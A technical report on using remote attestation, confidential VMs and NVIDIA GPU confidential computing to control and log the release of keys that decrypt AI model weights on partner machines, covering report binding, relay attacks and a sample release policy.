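# Remote attestation and key release as evidence of where model weights are decrypted

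## Why a developer lacks evidence about weights on partner machines

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party, with a signed report, what hardware and software it is running. The developer of an AI model can use attestation when the model runs on someone else's machines. The developer encrypts the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, before shipping them, and a key-release service sends the decryption key only to a machine whose report passes a check. Each grant or refusal is logged. Anyone who holds the readable weights can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, so the developer has good reason to want to know which machines have held them in readable form.

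At present, a developer often has little evidence of which partner machines hold its weights. For example, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use models from outside developers through Amazon Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, a page of the AWS documentation, the Bedrock team owns and runs one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into that account and deploys it there. The developer cannot access the account, so it sees neither Bedrock's logs nor customers' prompts. This is a sensible protection for customers, who may not want the developer to read what they type. But unless a private contract provides for more than the public documentation does, the developer has to ask AWS which servers in a region have held its weights in memory and take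 the answer on trust.

Developers can see even less of what happens on other partners' machines. NVIDIA has published a design for serving proprietary models inside environments that the customer controls, including the customer's own data centre. Developers also rent machines from "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 25 such providers. At some of them, the testers broke out of their own containers or virtual machines and reached other customers' data. Those failures are less relevant to the largest developers, which, as Nanos and colleagues note, usually rent whole physical machines and give the operator read-only access to their systems. A developer in that position keeps far more of its own logs, but the operator still controls the building and the hardware.

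### Why ordinary encryption does not settle it

Google encrypts stored data by default, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, protects data in transit. But while a program runs, its data ordinarily sits unencrypted in memory, a state that Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* calls "in use". The host operating system can read it there, and so can the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access to the machine.

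Weights are decrypted whenever a model runs, because the processor needs their actual values to multiply them with the user's input. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, finds the technique too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands.

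The partner's administrators control the host and the hypervisor, and they can duplicate or reconfigure a virtual machine through the cloud's administration interfaces. If one of them duplicates a machine that has the weights loaded, including its memory, a second machine then holds the weights in readable form, even though the disk and network encryption worked as designed. The only trace is a line in logs that the partner keeps and can alter.

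A partner can restrict its own staff. AWS designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, to give operators no access. AWS also put that guarantee in its service terms and had an outside firm review it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite this as a good example, but add that parties outside a provider can find such controls hard to verify.

The number of people at a partner who could reach the weights is disputed. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its security commitments, to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. The policy, since replaced, defined these as insiders who had persistent access to systems that process weights, or could request temporary access. Habryka, arguing with Anthropic staff on the forum LessWrong, objected that counting partners' employees as insiders would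 expand the category to some 2,000 or 3,000 people, when he and others had understood it to mean 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation did not matter, because a data-centre executive can more or less walk up to the machines. Another employee wrote that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment but could not discuss particular partnerships.

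Habryka thought theft by a partner was unlikely. He put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. His distinction between having permission to see the weights and being able to reach the machine does not depend on that estimate. A developer can learn very little from a list of authorised staff about where its weights have been readable.

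### The parts of an attested key release

A developer that wants more than the partner's word needs proof that the partner's administrators could not have faked. Such proof starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. A measurement is a hash of firmware, software or configuration that the machine includes in its attestation report. The developer can compare it with the hash of the version it approved.

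The string proves nothing by itself, because an administrator could type it in. The hardware therefore adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The developer also has to know that the public key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a program on somebody's laptop. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The chip maker signs a certificate for a key whose private half exists only inside the chip. Another certificate identifies the key that made that signature, and the chain continues up to a root key that the developer has stored in advance.

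Signed measurements would be of limited use if an administrator could still read the memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the host operating system, the hypervisor and the administrators. A confidential VM is an entire virtual machine running inside a CPU's TEE. AMD sells this as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX, and NVIDIA has extended the protection to its GPUs. Sources differ on whether TEEs withstand physical attacks. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that such enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Cohere, which sells a product built on them, lists physical attacks among the remaining risks, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Cohere's description is the safer one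 to rely on, and the difference matters a good deal when the partner has the chip in its own building.

In remote attestation, the checking side can send a random number that it has never used before. The chip includes the number in its report and signs the whole report, so the checking side can be sure that it has not received an old report from a machine that has since changed. RAND also uses "attestation" in a looser sense, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, but a hardware attestation report describes only the machine and the code.

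The key needs protection too. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the usual method: generate a data key, encrypt the data with it, encrypt ("wrap") the data key with a second key, and store the wrapped data key with the encrypted data. The second key stays in a central key service. One reason for using two keys is that Google's key service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A well-protected service keeps the second key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts internally and does not release its keys. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a stack of open-source software except for the key vault, which it requires to be backed by hardware.

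With envelope encryption, a key service's log does not record every decryption of the weights. The service unwraps one short data key, and whoever has that key can then decrypt every copy of the weights encrypted under it without another request or log entry. Logs from ordinary key services typically identify the requester by an account or credential, which a person can use from any machine that can reach the service. Attestation adds a signed description of the requesting machine.

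### Who does what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a formal standard. It includes a use case very close to that of weights on a partner's machines. A manufacturer installs a machine-learning model on devices it sells and wants to keep attackers, possibly including the customer, from seeing inside the model. A protected environment on the device attests to the manufacturer's service, which then releases either the model or a key to decrypt it.

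| Role | Task | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed attestation report | The partner's machine: the confidential VM and its GPUs |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's signing key and capabilities | The chip makers |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved components should have | The chip makers for firmware; for the rest, whoever builds the software |
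| Verifier | Checks the report against endorsements, reference values and a policy, and issues a result | The developer, a chip maker, the cloud provider or another outside service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The key-release service, acting for the developer |

Remote attestation can also give evidence to the customer rather than the developer. In Cohere's encrypted product, the relying party is the customer, whose software checks the machine before sending a prompt, and the verifier is Intel Trust Authority, a service of the chip maker. A product sold as "confidential" may therefore protect the customer's data without giving the developer any more evidence about its weights.

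Several of these roles can be filled by more than one party, and the developer's evidence depends on who fills them. This is clearest for the verifier, because a relying party that accepts a verifier's result trusts that verifier to be honest and competent. The evidence also depends on the route the report takes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the machine sends its report to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. A developer acting as the relying party can therefore keep a copy and have it examined again later. In their passport model, the machine sends the report to the verifier first and then presents the result to the relying party, so the developer has only the verifier's result unless the machine also hands over the original report.

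A developer has equal reason to doubt the reference values, which are the expected measurements of approved software. A matching measurement proves that the machine loaded that software, but the developer still has to trust whoever approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the cloud provider builds the program that decrypts the weights, the developer cannot be sure that the provider has not added a function that reveals them. They prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same audited source code and checks that the results are identical.

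The chip maker's endorsement typically covers every genuine chip of a given type, wherever it is, so it does not identify a particular device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from one manufacturer. To do this, the verifier needs to know the identities of individual devices. They add that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, which is why an organisation may trust a device on its own premises and distrust an identical one that belongs to someone else. This reason for distrust always applies to weights on a partner's machine, because the developer does not own the device.

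### Preventing theft and recording decryption

Writing on this subject tends to merge the aim of stopping people from getting the weights with the aim of giving the developer a record of where decryption was permitted. Google Cloud, for instance, recommends a central key service as a single point for restricting and auditing access to data. Either aim can succeed while the other fails.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes limits on the bandwidth out of the computing environments that hold its weights. Because weights are very large files, a low limit makes them slow to steal and gives defenders time to notice. Such a limit could stop every theft without recording which machines inside the environment had decrypted the weights. A log of key releases may list every machine that received the key and still not prevent an attacker from later reading the memory of one of them.

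Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the key service both to prevent illicit decryption and to keep a record of it. They advise developers to log each use of the service to decrypt weights, so that they can track down illicit uses, and suggest keeping it offline except when a machine needs the key, at least for particularly risky models. They also warn that a cloud provider hosting the service could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights itself. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and do the same. This weakness undermines prevention only if somebody exploits it, but it undermines the record even if nobody does, because the developer can no longer tell whether an uneventful log means that nothing happened.

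An entry in the key-release log is direct evidence that the service gave the key to something that presented an acceptable report at a certain time. To conclude that the key went to a particular machine in a particular building, the developer has to assume that the chip's signing key has stayed secret, that the verifier was honest, and that someone has confirmed that the chip is in that building. The absence of an entry is even harder to interpret. It is evidence that the weights were not readable on a machine only if no one could have obtained the key, or an unencrypted copy of the weights, by another route, and training normally leaves an unencrypted copy in the developer's own storage.

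## How the CPU and GPU prove what they are running

A server that runs a large model usually has one or two CPUs from AMD or Intel and several GPUs from NVIDIA. The CPUs run the operating system and load the weights, and the GPUs do almost all of the arithmetic. Each kind of processor signs its own attestation report under its manufacturer's certificates. A developer needs both reports because the weights pass through CPU memory before reaching GPU memory.

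GPU confidential computing requires a confidential VM. The partner assigns the GPU to the VM, and the NVIDIA driver inside the VM sets the GPU up. NVIDIA has published only outlines of this process and keeps most of the firmware closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest on an H100. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the drivers' exchanges with the GPU and compared the recordings with NVIDIA's patents, so some of their account of the chip's interior is inference.

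### How the CPU protects and measures a confidential VM

When the server powers on, its firmware checks signatures on the boot loader and the operating system before running them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the firmware compares these signatures with certificates stored on the motherboard. This check is useful to the partner but gives the developer little assurance, because the partner controls the motherboard. Confidential VMs are designed to withstand a stronger attacker, who controls the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, and can read the host's memory.

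The CPU gives each confidential VM its own temporary encryption key, which the hypervisor never receives. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data as it is written to the memory chips and decrypts it as it is read back.

With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still tamper with the VM by overwriting a page of memory or restoring an old one. In AMD's SEV-SNP, the hardware keeps a table of which VM owns each page and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a confidential VM's pages. Older versions of SEV lack this table, which is why Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP. On Intel chips with TDX, a small Intel-signed program called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the VM and controls the VM's private memory.

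The hypervisor supplies the initial contents of the VM's memory, so the CPU has to record what they were. A separate security processor on AMD chips, or the TDX module on Intel chips, hashes the initial pages and their addresses into one 384-bit launch measurement. The developer can compute the expected value in advance from the same files and settings.

Launch measurement covers the VM's initial memory, which usually holds only the firmware, the small program that starts the operating system. The operating system, the NVIDIA driver and the inference software load later, so a matching launch measurement by itself proves only that the approved firmware started.

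### Measuring the software that loads later

The launch measurement can also cover the operating-system kernel indirectly, if the initial memory includes hashes of the approved kernel and its start-up settings. The firmware then starts only the approved kernel.

The usual alternative is for each component to hash the next one before running it and to add the hash to a register. The register cannot be set to a chosen value. It changes only by this rule, where ‖ means that the two strings are joined end to end:

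new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

The register's final value depends on every component and on their order. A malicious program that loads late can add its own entries, but it cannot remove the entry that recorded its loading. To check the value, the verifier recomputes it from a log of the hashes and compares the result with the register.

Intel's TDX report contains four such registers. AMD's SEV-SNP report contains none, so operators usually add a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most laptops, to keep similar registers. The developer then also has to trust whoever supplies the virtual TPM.

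The disk needs separate protection because the partner supplies it. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that a TDX user has to trust the VM's entire operating system and protect the file system, for example with full-disk encryption. Without this, an approved kernel could start programs from a disk the partner has altered. A common remedy is a read-only disk whose overall hash is included in the measured start-up settings. The kernel checks each block against that hash and rejects any that has changed.

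All these measurements describe software at the moment it loaded. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in an approved program, or the program downloads and runs code without measuring it, the registers stay the same.

### What the CPU signs

Software inside the VM requests the attestation report and can supply 64 bytes of its own, which the CPU includes in the signed report. The report also contains the launch measurement, the version numbers of the CPU's security firmware, and the VM's security settings. One of these settings controls debugging. If debugging is on, the host can read the VM's memory, so a verifier has to reject the report even when every measurement matches.

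AMD's security processor signs attestation reports with a key that it derives from a secret in the chip and from the firmware version. AMD issues a certificate for that combination of chip and firmware version. On Intel, the TDX module first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A protected Intel program then checks the report and signs a version, called a "quote", that a remote verifier can use. Each company's certificates lead back to its own root key.

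### Starting an H100 in confidential mode

The partner has to switch on the GPU's protection. The H100 stores the mode setting in a small memory on the card, and an administrator can change it from the host or through the server's remote-management controller. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the change takes effect only after a reset. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until it has erased the previous contents, then sets up a firewall against the host.

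A partner could instead choose a developer mode, which keeps the encryption but enables performance counters that could reveal what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA (2025) states in release notes from August that a GPU started in this mode fails attestation. A verifier that checks the report will therefore detect this choice.

The GPU contains several small microcontrollers that start in a fixed order, each running only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. Gu and colleagues take the order from an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's forum:

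1. Permanent code in the GPU checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor. On some boards an external security chip checks it as well.
2. The Foundation Security Processor checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources.
3. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, a microcontroller that handles much of the confidential mode.

The firmware for the GPU System Processor comes with the driver. The driver copies it into unprotected memory, where the host could alter it. This is safe because the Foundation Security Processor makes its own copy and checks the signature on that copy before running it.

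A signature proves that NVIDIA wrote the firmware, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. A verifier can use measurements to reject the old version. NVIDIA also limits downgrades. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrading Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported.

Next, the driver in the VM sets up an encrypted session with the GPU using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating hardware devices. The two perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them derive a shared secret over a channel that others can read. This protects against eavesdropping, but a host between them could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU. The GPU therefore also has to authenticate itself with keys that trace back to its manufacture.

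The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues count six keys for the GPU System Processor, six for SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. The H100 has eight copy engines for secure transfers, and each has four keys, one for each direction at each of two levels of software privilege.

The H100 also divides its memory into a large compute protected region, where the weights and all intermediate results are meant to stay, and a small part that remains open to other devices. Once a compute core has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside it. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first.

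### What the host can still read on the GPU

The host normally controls a GPU through registers, which it reaches through a range of memory addresses called BAR0. An administrator can use these registers to read and change the GPU's settings. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks most of this access.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall with a program that simulated a hostile administrator. It read the H100's whole 16-megabyte window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode.

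| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

This is good evidence that the firewall exists and covers nearly all of the window, but weaker evidence that the 1,042 fields still readable are harmless. They presumably serve basic management tasks, but NVIDIA has not published what they do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why they need to stay open. The count could also be too low, because a readable register that contained zero would look the same as a blocked one. The program only read registers, so the result does not show which ones a hostile host could write to.

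The same researchers found that some information about the GPU's activity leaks through other channels between the CPU and GPU, but the contents of the main data transfers appeared to be encrypted.

### Inside a GPU attestation report

NVIDIA gives each H100 an identity at the factory by burning a unique private key into the chip's fuses. Nertney writes that NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacture. The developer has to take this on trust. Anyone with a copy of the private key could write software that passed as that GPU.

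The GPU signs reports with an attestation key, which it derives at each full reset from its fused secret and the measurements of certain firmware. A change in that firmware therefore produces a different attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

A verifier works through five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
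| Attestation | The GPU | The key that signed this report belongs to this GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU | This GPU is one that NVIDIA made |
| Provisioner | The driver | NVIDIA authorised the key that certifies individual GPUs |
| Model | The driver | The link between the provisioner and NVIDIA's root |
| Root | The driver, but replaced by the verifier's own copy | The starting point of trust |

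The verifier replaces the root because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false one, with a full set of false certificates beneath it. It also checks NVIDIA's revocation service for withdrawn certificates, since NVIDIA might withdraw one if a GPU's key had leaked. Nertney warns that a verifier working offline may rely on old revocation data. When the verifier runs inside the VM, the partner also controls its network connection and can block the check, so the verifier should treat a missing response as a failure.

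After the certificates pass, the verifier requests the report. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a format label, a size and a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the on-card firmware that starts the GPU. The records cannot cover every register and memory cell in the chip, so NVIDIA selected the ones it considered most important for security.

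NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for each driver version and one for each VBIOS version. The verifier uses the version numbers in the report to fetch the right pair, checks their signatures against another root certificate that it stores locally, and compares the measurements with the permitted values. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

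NVIDIA makes the chip, writes its firmware and publishes the values that count as correct. Because the GPU firmware is closed, the developer cannot rebuild it from source to check the hash, the way it can with the software inside the VM. A matching GPU report proves that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released, but the developer has to rely on NVIDIA for the quality of that firmware.

If every check passes, the VM's software can mark the GPU as ready. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked ready, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, users can also mark it ready by hand. A GPU running a model in confidential mode may therefore not have passed attestation, so the developer still needs to see the report or the result of checking it.

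### Tying the two reports to one machine

An NVIDIA blog post describes how the company's remote attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. Once both pass, the owner of the weights can send the decryption key to the VM. The post does not explain what ties the GPU's report to the CPU's measurements.

Two valid reports prove only that a genuine confidential VM and a genuine GPU exist, and the two could be in different buildings. A partner might combine a CPU report from one machine with a GPU report from another, a form of attack that researchers have studied. The GPU report, as Gu and colleagues describe it, does not identify the VM that uses the GPU, so the software in the VM has to link the GPU to the VM.

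The 64 bytes that this software can add to the CPU report make a sound procedure possible:

1. The key-release service generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the VM.
2. The VM's software obtains a report containing the nonce from each attached GPU, over the same encrypted session that it will use for the weights.
3. The software creates a new key pair. It hashes the nonce, the GPU reports and the new public key together. The SHA-512 hash function produces exactly 64 bytes.
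4. The software requests a CPU report with this hash in the free field.
5. The service has both kinds of report checked, recalculates the hash and encrypts the key to the weights with the VM's new public key.

The nonce rules out old reports. The hash prevents anyone from swapping a GPU report on the way to the service, and the new key pair means only the VM can decrypt the reply.

The conclusion that the GPUs belong to this VM still depends on software. The CPU report proves that the VM loaded approved programs, and the developer knows from the programs' source code that they request reports only from GPUs attached to the VM. If an approved program accepted a GPU report that arrived over the network, the GPU could be somewhere else even if every signature and hash were valid. A developer reviewing the VM's software should check whether any program accepts such reports.

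The nonce should come from the developer's side. In the procedure Nertney describes, NVIDIA's software kit generates a nonce of at least 128 bits. If the kit runs inside the VM, the nonce proves to the VM that the attestation is fresh, but doesn't prove this to a remote key-release service. NVIDIA's attestation service also stores each GPU's nonces for 24 hours and rejects repeats, but each server keeps its own list in memory, so a repeat sent to a different server might pass.

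In a simpler design, the VM itself runs the verifier that checks its GPUs. The key-release service then examines only the CPU report, which shows that the VM loaded the approved verifier. This ties the GPU to the VM quite well, because the same measured software checks the GPU and uses it. However, unless the VM sends a GPU report separately, the developer has no record of which GPU held the weights.

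A VM with eight GPUs needs eight GPU reports. Some Hopper systems also need reports from the switches that connect the GPUs.

### Where the weights are in plaintext

The weights arrive on the partner's disk or network encrypted with the developer's data key, so the host handles only ciphertext at this stage. After the VM receives the data key, its software decrypts the weights into the VM's private memory. The CPU encrypts that memory so the host cannot read it, but any program in the VM with sufficient privileges can read the weights and send them elsewhere. This memory is probably the easiest place to steal the weights from with software alone, so an approved VM should not allow the partner's administrators to log in.

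The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory directly, so the driver re-encrypts the weights with a session key and places them in a staging buffer (NVIDIA's "bounce buffer") that the host can also see. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, and decrypts it into the protected region. The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect any alteration. Both sides also count messages, so decryption fails if the host resends a recorded message.

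NVIDIA's software for this last transfer is closed, so Gu and colleagues could see which keys it requested but had to infer how it used them for weights. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a more direct observation from a newer GPU, the B200. They moved 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the CPU and recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, an average of about 517 KB per call, which matches the size of the staging buffer. Weights travel in the opposite direction when a model loads, but the result supports the general description.

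| Place | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| Partner's disk and network | Encrypted with the developer's data key |
| CPU cores and caches | Plaintext |
| VM's private memory | Plaintext to software in the VM; encrypted in the memory chips |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | Encrypted with a session key |
| GPU memory on the H100 | Plaintext behind the firewall |
| GPU cores | Plaintext |
| Links between GPUs, if weights cross them | Plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell |

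The H100 holds data as plaintext in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), even though confidential computing is often described as keeping data encrypted in use. The HBM sits in the same sealed package as the processor, so reading it directly would mean opening the package and probing tiny connections, with a good chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA's white papers exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the design is meant to withstand. The developer therefore relies on the firewall and the difficulty of the physical work to protect the plaintext.

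When the VM shuts down or the GPU resets, the session keys disappear and the GPU erases its memory. This does not affect any copy of the weights or the data key that left the VM earlier.

### Hopper, Blackwell and later GPUs

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its own memory. Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential computing, write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models on confidential hardware, writes that data in the GPU's cores and memory (HBM) is unencrypted. Tinfoil's account is more convincing because Asad and Grunseid tested speed but not security, and their list of the paths that confidential mode encrypts includes PCIe transfers, GPU commands and the links between GPUs, but not GPU memory.

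NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also suggest this. They mention encrypted traffic to video memory for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, but nothing similar for the B200. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips sit outside the processor's package, where someone could tap the wiring.

The clearest difference between the generations is in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Hopper has a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe, in which one confidential VM receives all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches that join them. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is encrypted, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. The switches therefore handle plaintext, so NVIDIA extended attestation to them in this mode. When several GPUs share a model, NVLink carries mostly intermediate results, but it also carries weights if one GPU copies them to another. Attesting the switches does not protect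 against someone who taps the NVLink connections.

Blackwell's NVLink hardware can encrypt this traffic, but software support came later. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper described encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one VM, while NVIDIA's release notes from the same month allowed only one B200 per VM and called the limit temporary. NVIDIA's later blog post lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with NVLink encryption, so developers who rely on older documents could get the current limit wrong. Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s in this mode in 2026.

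| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plaintext inside the package | Plaintext inside the package, according to Tinfoil |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPUs per confidential VM | One, or all eight in Protected PCIe mode | Up to eight |
| CPU-to-GPU transfers | Encrypted through a staging buffer | The same, with direct encrypted access planned |

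Direct encrypted access would remove the staging buffer. The CPU would let the GPU access the VM's private memory, and the PCIe hardware would encrypt the connection. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of this, but the CPU, firmware and operating system must support it too. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's 590 driver still used staging buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained initial support for the new method only in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid's B200s still used staging buffers that June.

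The new method would improve the developer's evidence as well as the speed. A trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU and collects its measurements before the VM accepts the GPU. The connection between a particular VM and a particular GPU would then depend on the CPU's security hardware as well as on the software in the VM.

NVIDIA's next generation of hardware extends the protected area from one server to a full rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain that covers 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. Because NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the GPUs, a developer using this system would have fewer companies to trust, but would lose the partial independence of having AMD or Intel vouch for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU.

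## How attestation controls the release of the decryption key

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for running proprietary models on customer-controlled machines relies on attested key release. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists the steps in order, from building the VM's software to serving the first request.

The architecture assigns separate roles to the developer, the partner that operates the servers, and a "key-release authority" that controls the settings of the verifier and the key-release service. In NVIDIA's example, the security company Fortanix supplies the software for both services. NVIDIA reports that this example was validated on Dell servers, each with AMD CPUs and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, and also lists the H100 and B200 as supported.

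### Preparing the image, the weights and the policy

The developer first builds the disk image for the confidential VM. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the inference server, the GPU libraries, an attestation client (the program that collects and sends the reports) and a few supporting parts, and remote login is disabled. The developer signs the image and records the measurements it should produce as reference values. The partner can use the signature to check that the image came from the developer. The verifier uses the measurements to tell whether the partner started that image or an altered one that copies the weights to disk.

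The measurements also cover how the partner starts the VM. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists differences that should prevent a VM from receiving its key, such as those in the virtual firmware, the kernel and even the number of virtual processors. A partner that wants to resize the VM therefore needs the developer to approve a new measurement first.

The developer then encrypts the weights and puts them inside the image, on attached storage, or on a server from which the VM downloads them after it starts. The choice matters little for secrecy because the partner sees only ciphertext in each case. Finally, the developer uploads the key and a release policy to the key-release service.

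### Launching the VM and checking its reports

The partner prepares the server's firmware and host operating system, turns on the GPUs' confidential mode, assigns the GPUs to the VM and starts the VM. The partner can start an altered image or leave confidential mode off, but a VM started that way cannot get the decryption key. The partner can also refuse to start the VM, so the developer and the customer still depend on the partner for availability.

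An approved VM also starts without the key. Its attestation client gets a fresh nonce from the verifier. The client uses the hash in the CPU report to tie together the nonce, the GPU reports and a new public key, then sends all of this to the verifier, which checks for the following faults.

| Fault | What the verifier finds | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The partner resends an old report | The nonce is not the one just issued | A machine that has since changed passes as approved |
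| The partner alters the image or launch settings | A measurement matches no reference value | Unapproved software receives the key |
| The firmware is out of date | The version is too low, or its hash is not on the approved list | An attacker uses a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed |
| GPU confidential mode is off, or CPU debugging is on | The settings differ from the policy | The host reads the weights from memory |
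| A manufacturer has revoked a certificate | The certificate is on the revocation list | Someone uses a signing key that may have leaked |
| Reference values or revocation data are missing or expired | The verifier cannot finish the check | The partner avoids a check by blocking the network |

NVIDIA requires a refusal in the last case too. This reduces availability somewhat, because an honest site with a broken network connection also gets no key.

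If the checks pass, the key-release service must still determine whether the requester is allowed to have that key. Otherwise, a VM approved to run a less valuable model could obtain the key to a more valuable one. The service therefore confirms the requester's identity as well as the verifier's result.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar design for Kubernetes, software that runs programs in packages called containers across many machines. The attestation service can forward reports to a checking service run by NVIDIA or Intel. After a successful check, the VM receives a token and presents it to request the key. The token should expire quickly and include the VM's public key, because otherwise anyone who copied the token could use it to request the key.

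Once the VM has the key, its software decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads the model and begins to accept requests.

### Why the service encrypts the key to a public key in the report

NVIDIA's flow sends the key over "a secure channel". An ordinary encrypted connection would not be enough, because the partner might control the other end.

A dishonest administrator could run the approved VM on a genuine server and his own program on a laptop. The laptop requests the key, receives the nonce and forwards it to the VM. It then collects the VM's reports and sends them to the verifier. Every signature is valid, every measurement matches and the nonce is fresh. If the service then sends the key back over the same connection, the laptop can read it, because the connection's encryption protects the key only from third parties.

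To prevent this, the service encrypts the decryption key with the VM's new public key. The laptop can still relay the messages, but only the VM holds the private key that decrypts the reply. If the administrator substitutes his own public key, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed CPU report, and he cannot sign a new report without the chip's signing key.

An attacker could try to make the VM request a report containing his public key, because the CPU signs whatever the VM's software puts in the report's free field. The attestation client must therefore generate the key pair itself and never accept a public key from outside. A developer can confirm that it does this by reading the client's source code, and the measurements then prove that the VM loaded that version.

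Products secure key release in different ways. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) describes a system that puts the fingerprint of the VM's TLS certificate in the attestation report, so the other party can tell whether its connection ends inside the VM. Corvex (2026), a GPU rental company, says it protects the key transfer with temporary keys and a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. Fortanix's verifier issues a certificate to each VM that passes attestation, and a separate key store releases the keys. If a key store accepts such a certificate as proof of attestation, the VM can keep requesting keys without a new check until the certificate expires.

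### A sample release policy

A policy for one model at one site could read as follows.

Release the key to Model A, version 3, only if all of these statements are true:

1. The free field of the CPU report matches the hash of the GPU reports, the VM's public key and a nonce that the verifier issued less than two minutes ago and has not accepted before.
2. A genuine AMD processor with SEV-SNP signed the CPU report, and AMD has not revoked any of its certificates.
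3. The processor's security firmware is at or above the minimum version, and debugging is off.
4. The launch measurement and the measurements of all software loaded later match release 3.2 of the developer's image.
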